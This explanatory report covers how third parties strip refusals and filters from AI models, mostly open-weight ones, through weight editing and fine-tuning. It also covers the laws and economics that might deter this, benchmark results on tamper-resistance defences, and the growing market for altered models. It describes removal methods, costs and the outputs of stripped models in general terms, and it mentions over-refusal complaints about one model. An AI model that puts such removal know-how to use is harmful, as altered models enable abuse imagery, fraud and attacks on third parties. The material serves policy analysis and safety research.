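# Third-party tampering with AI safeguards, and the law that deters it

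## Safeguards, the people who tamper with them, and the laws that may apply

Companies usually release AI systems with safeguards, which are measures built into or around a system to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Outsiders can often remove these safeguards. At the end of August 2026, a Palo Alto start-up removed the mechanism that makes GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, refuse requests, and offered the modified model to customers, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

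Tampering means removing, disabling, altering or getting round a safeguard without the consent of whoever put it there, or against the law. Consent is not always clear-cut. Z.ai released a related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and resell what it covers, and a company that publishes on those terms has arguably agreed in advance to almost anything. The tamperer is always a third party, someone other than the provider that developed and released the system. When an AI system breaks out of its own developer's tests, there is no third party, and the legal questions are different.

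### The layers of safeguard and who controls them

A provider's control over a model after release depends mostly on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numerical parameters, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. A provider can offer a hosted service, keeping the weights on its own computers and letting people use the model over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets out seven levels of access from fully closed to fully open. At one of the middle levels, the provider keeps the weights but lets customers retrain the model for their own needs. This arrangement causes more trouble than its place on the scale suggests.

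The innermost layer is refusal training. People rate a model's answers or write better ones, and training adjusts the weights until the model declines harmful requests. Developers also attack their own models with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, and then train against the ones that work. Because the results of this training are stored in the weights, the provider keeps control of them on a hosted service, while anyone with a copy of an open-weight model controls them in that copy.

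Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, can undo refusal training cheaply. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an early demonstration by researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM. They used OpenAI's customisation service to override many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety features, which took ten harmful examples and cost 20 cents. Doing the same to Meta's downloadable Llama 2 took about the same cost and effort. A hosted model that customers could fine-tune therefore carried risks close to those of a downloadable one.

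Those models are long obsolete, but open-weight models still have the same weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, edited the weights of GLM-5.3 and ran the altered copy through three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reported that the original scored about 90% on all three tests, while the altered copy scored 3%, 2% and 12% with no significant loss of ability.

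Filters are programs, separate from the model, that screen a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. On a hosted service, they run on machines the user does not control. A provider can also publish filters alongside open weights, which helps because honest deployers will leave them on. But anyone running the model can choose to run it without the filters, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trivial for those users to disable.

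Account and identity checks are possible only where users need an account. The provider of a hosted service can ask who a customer is, watch for patterns of misuse and cut the customer off. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to the newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had a similar worry and held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them. Registration works for as long as the provider enforces it, but a delay ends when the weights are published, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can still take copies down, which stops many casual users but not someone who has already saved a copy.

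Content labels are attached to a model's output, not the model itself. Some are watermarks, which can be a slight bias in word choice or a faint pattern in an image's pixels or a sound wave. Others are data stored in the file. Whether the model is hosted or open matters less than usual here, because once a file leaves the service, whoever has the file controls the label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares labels to fingerprints in criminal forensics, which investigators find useful even though people can remove or forge them.

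The last layer limits what a machine may do. A partially automated car may use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, and a drone may carry a map of airspace it will not enter. The equivalent for a software agent is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which, for example, the agent cannot post to the internet or edit the computer's files. The organisation running the agent sets its sandbox. Control of a car or drone is split, because the owner has the hardware and the manufacturer often keeps some control over the software through updates.

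Providers stack these layers because each of them sometimes fails, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Publishing the weights removes most of them. Only what the provider trained into the weights, or kept out of them, is certain to remain. Keeping harmful material out seems to be the more durable approach. The 2026 report cites research in which removing such material from the training data was ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some beneficial abilities too.

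### Who gains and who loses

The person who removes a safeguard is often not the person who benefits from its removal. A modifier, someone who changes a released model, may do the work once and post the result for everyone. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models in which modifiers had edited the weights to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Some modifiers act on principle. The developer of one popular removal tool told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, creating a stifling intellectual climate.

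Sellers of tools, or of access to altered models, stand to make money. The Palo Alto start-up targets developers who are annoyed that mainstream models refuse security work, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that its own models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. "Unrestricted" is therefore partly a marketing term, since a seller can remove one company's safeguards and add fewer of its own.

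Users of altered models get answers that the safeguards would have blocked, and privacy if they run the model on their own computer, but they lose a check on their own behaviour. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some altered models respond to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful encouragement. He worried about the effect on someone with no other social connection. This evidence is anecdotal, and better evidence will be hard to get because nobody can observe what people type into a model on their own machine.

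A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, often inside its own product. Removing a safeguard can make that product turn fewer customers away, but the deployer also inherits any flaws in the altered model. No provider can push a repair to that model, whereas the provider of a hosted service can repair its model for every customer at once.

The provider's loss from tampering depends on how it releases the model. A provider that hosts the model supplies the computing power for the abuse, and the harmful answer appears under its name. A provider that releases the weights mostly loses the ability to see what people do with the model.

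Tampering does not benefit its victims, who are the people in fabricated sexual images or the owners of accounts that someone broke into with a model's help. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A victim has usually signed no agreement with anyone who handled the model, and may be unable to identify them because open-weight models tend to pass through many hands, often in several countries, before they do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held responsible for a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes.

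### Removal, evasion and misused access

People use the word "jailbreaking" loosely for three acts that differ in what they do to the safeguard.

Removal changes the system itself, so once someone has edited or fine-tuned the refusals out of a copy of a model, they are gone for every later user of that copy. Evasion gets an answer, or a conversation's worth of answers, without changing the model. The next user meets the same refusals, and the provider can train the model against the trick once it learns of it. Such tricks are plentiful; one crowd-sourced exercise cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Misused access leaves the safeguard intact but defeats the check on who may use the system, for instance with a stolen password or somebody else's account.

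American law separates these acts because its main computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is about entry. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who "exceed authorized access". For years many courts read the second phrase to cover any use that a website's owner had forbidden. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people with lawful access exceed it only by entering areas of the computer that are off limits to them, not merely by breaking the rules.

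The legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply that ruling to AI. Someone who gets past a login has bypassed an access barrier, and claims of that kind are well tested. A user who rephrases a question until the model answers has only typed questions, as the service invites everyone to do, and Henderson and Lemley find it hard to call that hacking. A claim of unauthorized access looks even weaker when someone removes safeguards from an open-weight model, since the provider has already released every parameter. They give the example of a person who disables the filter on a downloaded image model and makes intimate images of someone without consent. The images may well be illegal, but they think the provider would still have no claim under the Act.

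Other scholars disagree, arguing that a trained refusal can work as a gate, so that a person who removes it gains unauthorised access to the part of the model that would help with, say, a cyberattack. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a hosted service, where the provider owns the computer, but much less so for a downloaded copy, where the modifier owns the computer and the statute protects computers, not models.

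If Henderson and Lemley are right, computer-crime law applies least to removing safeguards, which does the most lasting damage because one altered copy can serve any number of people. Misused access, which leaves the safeguard intact, is the easiest of the three to prosecute. Evasion falls in between, but the provider seldom needs to go to court because it can close the account.

### Lawful and useful reasons to remove a safeguard

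Some of the gap is worth keeping. To measure how much protection GLM-5.3's refusals gave, Anthropic had to make a copy without them, and Casper and colleagues treat such tampering tests as necessary for judging the risk of any open release. Security testers need a model that will write attacks so they can test their own defences. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that unguarded models also help to catch bad actors, and Hunter said police may use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

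A more everyday reason to remove safeguards is to avoid needless refusals. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests that touched on cybersecurity or biology. A biology teacher who modifies a model to prevent such refusals is removing a safeguard, in the ordinary sense, but harming nobody.

People also remove safeguards by accident. The study behind the 20-cent demonstration also found that fine-tuning on popular, benign data could weaken a model's refusals. A firm that adapts a model for legal drafting or medical notes may therefore release a less safe model without knowing it. A ban on removing safeguards that ignored intent would apply to that firm as well as to people who tamper deliberately.

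Private rules can deter good-faith researchers. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms may discourage researchers while doing little to stop bad actors. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies voluntarily commit to shielding good-faith safety research from some legal liability and to not closing researchers' accounts over it. The most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, since little except motive distinguishes a researcher's altered model from a criminal's.

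### The legal routes in outline

Five kinds of law can bear on tampering. A direct ban makes tampering itself an offence, regardless of its consequences. Computer-crime law punishes unauthorised access, and related anti-circumvention rules forbid breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Contract law lets a provider forbid the removal of safeguards in its licence or terms of use, but binds only those who agreed. Civil liability lets an injured person sue for damages, and is the only one of the five routes that a victim can start alone. Regulation can require providers and deployers to build in safeguards or ensure that they withstand tampering. Gizmodo noted that in September 2026 the United States had no federal policy requiring developers to include particular safeguards. Some laws combine these routes. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of open-weight models to watermark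 output and to include a licence term obliging users to keep the watermark working. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone can enforce such a term, and would prefer that legislatures and courts act against the harmful conduct directly.

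## Why people remove safeguards that are cheap to defeat

Laws against tampering deter people only by changing what they expect to gain or lose. An inequality captures the bargain. Tampering pays when

B > C + pL

where B is the gain from tampering, C is the cost of removing the safeguard, p is the chance of a penalty and L is the size of the penalty. B need not be money. It can be an answer that the original model refused to give, or the satisfaction of defying a large company.

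The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility, roughly the average value to them of the possible outcomes, exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He writes expected utility as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of punishment, Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological reward, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the person places on a sum of money. For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. If Y is the gain from removing the safeguard minus the cost of removal (B − C) and f is the penalty L, that person does better by removing it than by doing nothing exactly when B > C + pL.

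Suppose a reseller removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells access to it. The figures are invented. The reseller makes $480,000 a year (B), spends $10,000 on the removal (C) and risks a $5 million penalty (L).

| Chance of a penalty in the year | Most the reseller can lose | Expected cost, C + pL | Does tampering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5 million | $110,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $5 million | $510,000 | No |
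| 10% | $300,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| 100% | $300,000 | $310,000 | Yes |

With a $5 million penalty, tampering stops being profitable when the chance of being penalized reaches about 9.4%. The lower two rows describe a reseller who owns only $300,000. A court can still award $5 million, but nobody can collect more than the reseller owns. Better detection would not deter this reseller, because tampering is profitable even if the penalty is certain.

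### When the penalty exceeds what the tamperer owns

Lawyers call people who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects accident law. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. In Shavell's model, a person who is liable for any accident, however careful they were, takes no care if their assets are below a certain threshold, and takes more care as their assets rise above it.

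A negligence rule, under which only careless people pay, deters people with limited assets better than strict liability does. Taking proper care removes their liability entirely instead of just making an accident less likely, so they take it even when they own somewhat less than the harm they could cause. This could matter for a firm that fine-tunes a model for legal drafting and can test whether its refusals still work. It matters much less for a reseller whose customers are paying for a model without refusals.

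Insurance alone does not fill the gap. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. Shavell (2005) instead considers requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets before they engage in a risky activity. That could work for licensed businesses, but an anonymous seller would presumably ignore the requirement.

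Limited assets also undermine a tempting way to save money on enforcement. Becker pointed out that catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries, whereas catching fewer and punishing them harder can keep the expected punishment the same at lower cost. To deter the invented reseller at a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $23.5 million. A large company might take that threat seriously, but someone with $300,000 would not. (Becker also cites a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence.)

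Prison and orders to close a business can punish even people who have no money. Becker measures the cost of prison to offenders as their lost earnings plus the value they place on lost freedom and consumption. A closure order takes away future income that no damages award could take, at least until the seller reopens under another name.

### One removal serves everyone

Bypassing a machine guard defeats only that guard, whereas anyone can download a copy of an altered model. After the first modifier has done the work of removing the safeguards (a later section gives measurements), everyone else can use the result with almost no effort.

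Someone who finds a safeguard mildly annoying would not spend $10,000 or put in a week's work to remove it, but may well use a free download. For people who run the copy unseen on their own computers, p is also close to zero. With C and pL both near zero, almost any positive B is enough to make tampering worthwhile.

Most of the harm from tampering with AI safeguards falls on other people. People who defeat the guard on their own press risk their own fingers, so they face a kind of penalty even without a law. Someone who uses an altered image model to fabricate sexual pictures suffers none of the victim's injury. Becker treats crime as part of a wider class of activities that harm other people, and says this harm is usually why societies outlaw things. The tamperer's B, C and L include none of this harm unless the law adds it. They also leave out benefits to others, such as when a security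 tester uses an unguarded model to prevent attacks. The inequality therefore predicts who will tamper, but a legislature cannot use it to decide which tampering to stop.

### Motives on the factory floor

Researchers can study motives more easily in factories than among AI users, because an inspector can examine a machine in person. In September 2003, Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose federation is now called DGUV, started a two-year project on tampering in metalworking firms. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the results of two surveys.

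*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a survey of 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and workplace safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed nearly 37% of the protective devices on machines, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These are experts' estimates, not counts, and the safety specialists working inside firms put the total lower, at just under a third. Of the reasons respondents gave for bypassing, 43% were about time: faster work, pressure to perform or higher output.

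The other survey examined 202 actual cases that inspectors had noticed or employees had reported, so it probably over-represents tampering that is easy to see. The results fit the inequality fairly well. DGUV found that bypassing a device took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything special. About a quarter of operators said they gained speed or output. Management tolerated the tampering in almost 60% of cases, and in about 14%, operators were expected to tamper. In a few cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown operators how.

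Roughly 30 to 40% of the machines that people had tampered with to run automatic or set-up mode offered no safe way to do the job without tampering. Old equipment was not to blame, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later. When operators bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left it bypassed during automatic running in more than two-thirds of cases.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a follow-up survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, in which 839 people estimated that safeguards were out of action at least some of the time on 27.2% of machines. The drop from the earlier figure of 37% doesn't necessarily show an improvement, because the earlier figure was a share of devices in metalworking and the new one is a share of machines across all industries. For wood and metal firms alone, the new figure was 39.6%.

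In the follow-up, about 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches in. DGUV attributes this to light barriers getting in the way less. They may also be harder to bypass, in which case part of the difference reflects the effort of defeating them rather than the benefit. At firms where managers tolerated tampering, 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. One would expect this if tolerance removes the chance of a penalty, but it is only a correlation, and lax managers may also buy worse machines.

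The international standard for interlocks, devices that stop a machine from running while its guard is open, is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). It contains a clause called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and an annex to help designers assess that motivation. The trade magazine SHP describes the aim as interlocks that do not interfere with production or slow it down. The standard defines "defeat" as a reasonably foreseeable act, done by hand or with readily available objects, so designers are not expected to stop a determined engineer with special equipment.

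KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, gives designers three principles: leave operators little incentive to defeat a safety device, make the device hard to defeat, and have the machine detect tampering. In the inequality, these lower B, raise C and raise p. According to the article, the incentive matters most, because anything added to a badly designed machine can only be corrective.

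### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

A safeguard can also irritate the public so much that they get rid of it through politics. To meet a US federal safety standard, carmakers fitted their 1974 models with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Belt use rose at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites observations at 138 sites, where 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore belts, against 28% in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light. The gains faded as many motorists disconnected the interlock or found ways round it.

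Ownership seems to have affected how well seat-belt buzzers and lights worked. In a study of rental cars, they raised belt use from 23% of trips to about 50%. Another study found no significant effect in cars that people owned. The Transportation Research Board attributes the difference partly to renters being less likely than owners to disable the system. A person running a downloaded AI model is in the owner's position, while a customer of a hosted service is closer to the renter's.

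The law put little pressure on owners. In February 1974 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (1974), took the position that dealers could not disconnect an interlock as part of a sale. It also supported a bill that would extend the ban to repair shops, but not to owners. In October 1974, after what NHTSA's *Technical Approaches to Increase Seat Belt Use* (2020) calls "overwhelming negative public reaction", Congress barred the agency from requiring interlocks, accepting them as one way to meet a standard, or requiring buzzers that last more than eight seconds. A 2012 law let the agency accept interlocks again, but under the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* it still may not require them.

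The interlock was partly meant to raise C, since regulators hoped it would stop the two most popular tricks for silencing the earlier buzzer. But it also raised B. Drivers could ignore a buzzer, but a car that would not start gave everyone who didn't wear a belt a reason to disable the system, and fewer than one in five Americans wore one then. Safeguards on AI models can backfire in the same way, because each harmless request that a model refuses makes a copy without refusals more attractive.

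A gentler design did better in a 2009 trial with 101 commercial drivers in the United States and Canada. Unbelted drivers had to either buckle up or wait several seconds before they could shift into gear. NHTSA reports that average belt use rose by 37 to 40% relative to the ordinary reminder. These were work vehicles, so the drivers probably had less freedom to tamper than private owners.

### Four ways to change the result

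Providers can lower B by giving people less reason to want the altered version. They can reduce needless refusals, or give vetted users a less restricted model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for organisations that register for cybersecurity work. In Becker's model, too, better earnings from legal activity reduce offending. Vetted access won't dissuade someone who wants to attack a hospital, but it can still reduce the income of whoever sells to that person. If the invented reseller faced a 5% chance of the full $5 million penalty, its expected cost would be $260,000, and losing just under half of its revenue to legitimate alternatives would make the business unprofitable. However, a more permissive model may also answer some requests it should have refused, and criminals may get hold of vetted accounts.

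Raising C means making safeguards harder to remove. If removal cost the reseller $400,000 instead of $10,000, the business would be unprofitable even if the chance of the full penalty were only 2%. But once someone else removes the safeguard and posts the result, the reseller's cost falls to almost nothing. The safeguard therefore has to be too expensive to remove, even for the most capable person willing to publish the result, who may be a hobbyist with no interest in profit.

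The chance of a penalty, p, is the product of several chances. Suppose, again with invented figures, that investigators notice half of all sellers and identify 40% of those, that a quarter of the identified sellers are in countries that will cooperate, and that half of the resulting cases succeed. Then p is 2.5%. Better detection alone would not raise p above the reseller's 9.4% threshold, because p would only reach 5% even if investigators noticed every seller. Public sellers are at least easier to find than users, since they have to advertise and take payments.

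Seat-belt laws roughly illustrate the effect p can have. In 2002, police in some American states could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while in most others they needed another reason for the stop. The Transportation Research Board reports belt use of 80% in the stricter group and 69% in the rest, though the states may have differed in other ways.

Raising L is the easiest change to write into a statute, but it is the least effective against sellers with few assets. It has more effect on a business with something to lose, such as a deployer that builds an altered model into its product or a payment company that serves the reseller.

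### Tamperers who do not calculate

One objection is that hardly anyone works through an inequality before downloading a model, and the German study supports it. More than half of the machine operators were unclear about the consequences of tampering, either at work or in law. On a six-point scale of danger, they rated their own bypassed machines at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists put the figure at 4.23. DGUV's psychologists argued that people seldom weigh the risks of a task they do often, and that after doing it many times without an accident, they conclude it is safe.

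Becker anticipated part of this objection, denying that the theory assumes "perfect knowledge" or "lightning-fast calculation". It needs only that people offend less when the returns get worse. This defence is fair for gains and costs, since an operator who can see the workpiece through the guard has no reason to remove it, even if they never think about risk. It is weaker for penalties, because a fine that people have never heard of cannot deter them. For ordinary users, then, lowering B and raising C look more promising than raising p or L.

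Sellers of tampering services have to set prices, pay for computing power and keep a payment provider willing to deal with them, so they will notice when fines or closed accounts reduce their profits. This inference rests on how businesses generally work, not on evidence about these sellers, but it seems likely to hold for any who depend on the income.

People who modify models on principle and give them away are hard to deter, because they make no profit that a fine could wipe out. They also supply everyone else, including sellers, with already altered models. But most of them rely on a hosting site to distribute those models, and the site is usually a company with assets, lawyers and a known address.

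## Removing safeguards from downloadable models

Altered models are plentiful because refusals are much easier to remove than abilities. A developer first trains a language model on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its abilities, including chemistry and programming. Refusal training comes later and is far smaller. It mostly changes when the model uses those abilities and leaves the abilities themselves intact. Someone who wants malicious code therefore only has to remove the model's refusals, because it can already program.

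The copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic altered fits this account, since it lost nearly all its refusals but no significant ability. Removing safeguards also exposes more dangerous capabilities in larger models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes software for measuring the difference between a model with refusal training and the same model without it. In a case study, the researchers gave multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the larger models got more of them right.

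A provider can't lock any part of a downloadable model's file. A phone maker can build in a chip that stops altered software from starting, but a model's weights are a list of numbers, and anyone who has the list can change them, even if the licence forbids it. Some people fine-tune the model on examples of it complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. Others suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal, which takes no further training. Anyone running the model can also leave out the filters meant to run alongside it.

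The provider cannot see or undo these changes, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this loss of control as permanent. The refusals in a published model therefore stay the same after release, while the methods for removing them keep improving.

### Ten minutes without specialist hardware

The 20-cent demonstration of 2023 still needed harmful examples and someone who could fine-tune a model. Noam Schwartz of the security firm Alice told NPR that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

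In May 2026 Alice and the Financial Times tested this. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the newspaper used a free automated tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

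The article gives examples but no rates, and it doesn't report how many questions the testers asked or whether an expert checked the answers. A lethal dose is also the kind of fact found in toxicology references. The test is good evidence that removing safeguards has become easy, but weak evidence about what a criminal would gain from it. Both models were more than a year old, but safeguards on newer ones seem no harder to remove, since the tool's developer told the paper that he had removed them from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

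Google replied that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment. A person close to Meta said it assesses its open models before release and holds back any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce the danger. Neither company claimed that it could prevent removal. Since somebody will soon make a copy with the refusals removed, an evaluation before launch is useful against this technique only if the company also tests such a copy.

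GitHub, which hosts the tool's code, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security work overall.

Larger models cost more to alter, though still not much. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a post on a Dutch technology blog, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, roughly an eighth of what the invented reseller spent on removal. The computing involved is a tiny fraction of the amount that would make a modifier count as a provider under European rules.

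### Training refusals to survive tampering

Providers could make safeguards harder to remove by training a model to resist their removal. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, but tested them on different models against different attacks, which made the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often reported that a model had withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defended models, the best withstood several hundred steps.

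Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba and had up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or misuse. Most of the attacks used harmful training data, but two used harmless data to imitate a firm that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. For each model and attack, software tried 40 variations of the attack and kept the most damaging one.

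A grading program scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model also kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Without that condition, a crude attack can look more successful than it is, because it can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be much help. When the researchers dropped the condition, one Alibaba model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

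No model withstood every attack. The most damaging attack on each model produced a harm score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One defended version of Llama 3 8B used CRL, which changes how a model represents harmful content internally, and another used TAR, which simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it.

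| Version of Llama 3 8B | Harm score after the worst attack | Exam score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR made the model somewhat safer but much less capable, given that guessing alone would score roughly 10% on this exam. About eight points of the drop in its score came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would choose the weakened model when the undefended one is free.

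The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average harm score under hostile attack by no more than 0.04. Two other defences cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and hostile attacks still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70.

Some defences did better when the attack was weak. In one test, the attacker could run at most 64 training steps on data only 2% of which was harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, reduced the harm score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength attacks still reached a harm score of at least 0.82 against every defence in this experiment, tuned or not. Defences of this kind may therefore help a firm whose training data contains a few bad examples, without stopping someone determined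 to remove the model's refusals.

Most of these models are small by current standards, but larger models don't seem any harder to tamper with. In a preliminary test, Llama 3 70B reached a harm score of 0.93 under a type of attack that raised the 8-billion-parameter version's score to 0.83.

A company that publishes a model's weights has to build in every defence before release, whereas a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can also control the training as it happens or repair the model afterwards.

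### Leaving dangerous material out

The defences that Hossain and colleagues tested all try to preserve refusals. Filtering the training data instead aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals exposes less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a tenfold advantage over later defences, which makes filtering the most promising approach so far. OpenAI used it for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, according to the Financial Times.

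Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the paper that filtering could leave a model "naive" and unable to tell when somebody is using it maliciously. This worry is reasonable for a hosted model but matters less for an open-weight one, because someone modifying the model can remove the refusals that depend on such recognition. Ethayarajh also doubted that a model would behave well just because it had never seen harmful data.

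A bigger problem is that people can restore the filtered material by fine-tuning the model on it or supplying it in documents with a request. But they have to find the material first, so filtering still hinders those who don't know how to find it.

Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can probably leave out research on making a virus more lethal without annoying many customers. But attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a model without those skills would be a poor programmer. Developers may also not foresee the danger. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that Z.ai said its model's hacking abilities had developed faster than the company expected.

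### The market for altered models

NPR's figure of over 6,000 altered models on Hugging Face in May 2026 covers only those whose modifiers edited the refusals out directly. Michigan Public, citing the counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, reports that these outnumber models altered by other methods. If the counts are comparable, the site had between 6,000 and about 12,000 altered models in total.

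The developer of the tool in the newspaper's test told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. That averages about 3,700 downloads each. These are the developer's own figures. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download many versions of the same model, but no public count includes copies that people make and keep to themselves.

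Some models are free to download but far too large to run on an ordinary laptop. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB. A company with enough hardware can therefore sell access to an altered model, even when the altered weights cost little to produce.

Abliteration, the Palo Alto start-up that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, takes its name from a slang term for editing out refusals. KIberblick dates the release of the original weights to 28 August 2026, and Abliteration launched its version three days later.

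According to Gizmodo, the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and claims that it retains the original model's full reasoning and coding ability. It markets the product for offensive security work, testing AI agents and red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. These uses are legitimate, but advertising the product for them does little to stop criminals from using it, because a request to break into one's own network looks much like a request to break into somebody else's.

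The model can't produce images or video, and Abliteration's spokesperson described further limits on child sexual abuse and self-harm. Abliteration hosts the model, so it could filter requests and close accounts. How much it blocks is largely a business decision, and a regulator could much more easily influence a company in California than thousands of anonymous uploaders.

Critics worry about both the company and its imitators. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies selling jailbroken versions of other companies' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was alarmed that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

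In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe predicts a criminal version of the same trade, a "dark economy" in which sellers offer access to powerful open-weight models much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Abliteration operates openly and is not part of such an economy, but its launch shows how quickly a seller can start once a model's weights are public.

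### How much danger removal adds

How much harm removing safeguards causes depends on what people could have done with the safeguards in place. For sexual abuse imagery, the widespread use of modified image models shows that removal is already causing harm. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but this lag gives little protection because producing such imagery doesn't take a state-of-the-art model.

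There is much less evidence about violence and fraud. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a safeguard-removal tool to another member who wanted help with scam calls. These cases suggest that criminals are interested in altered models, but not that such a model has made a crime possible.

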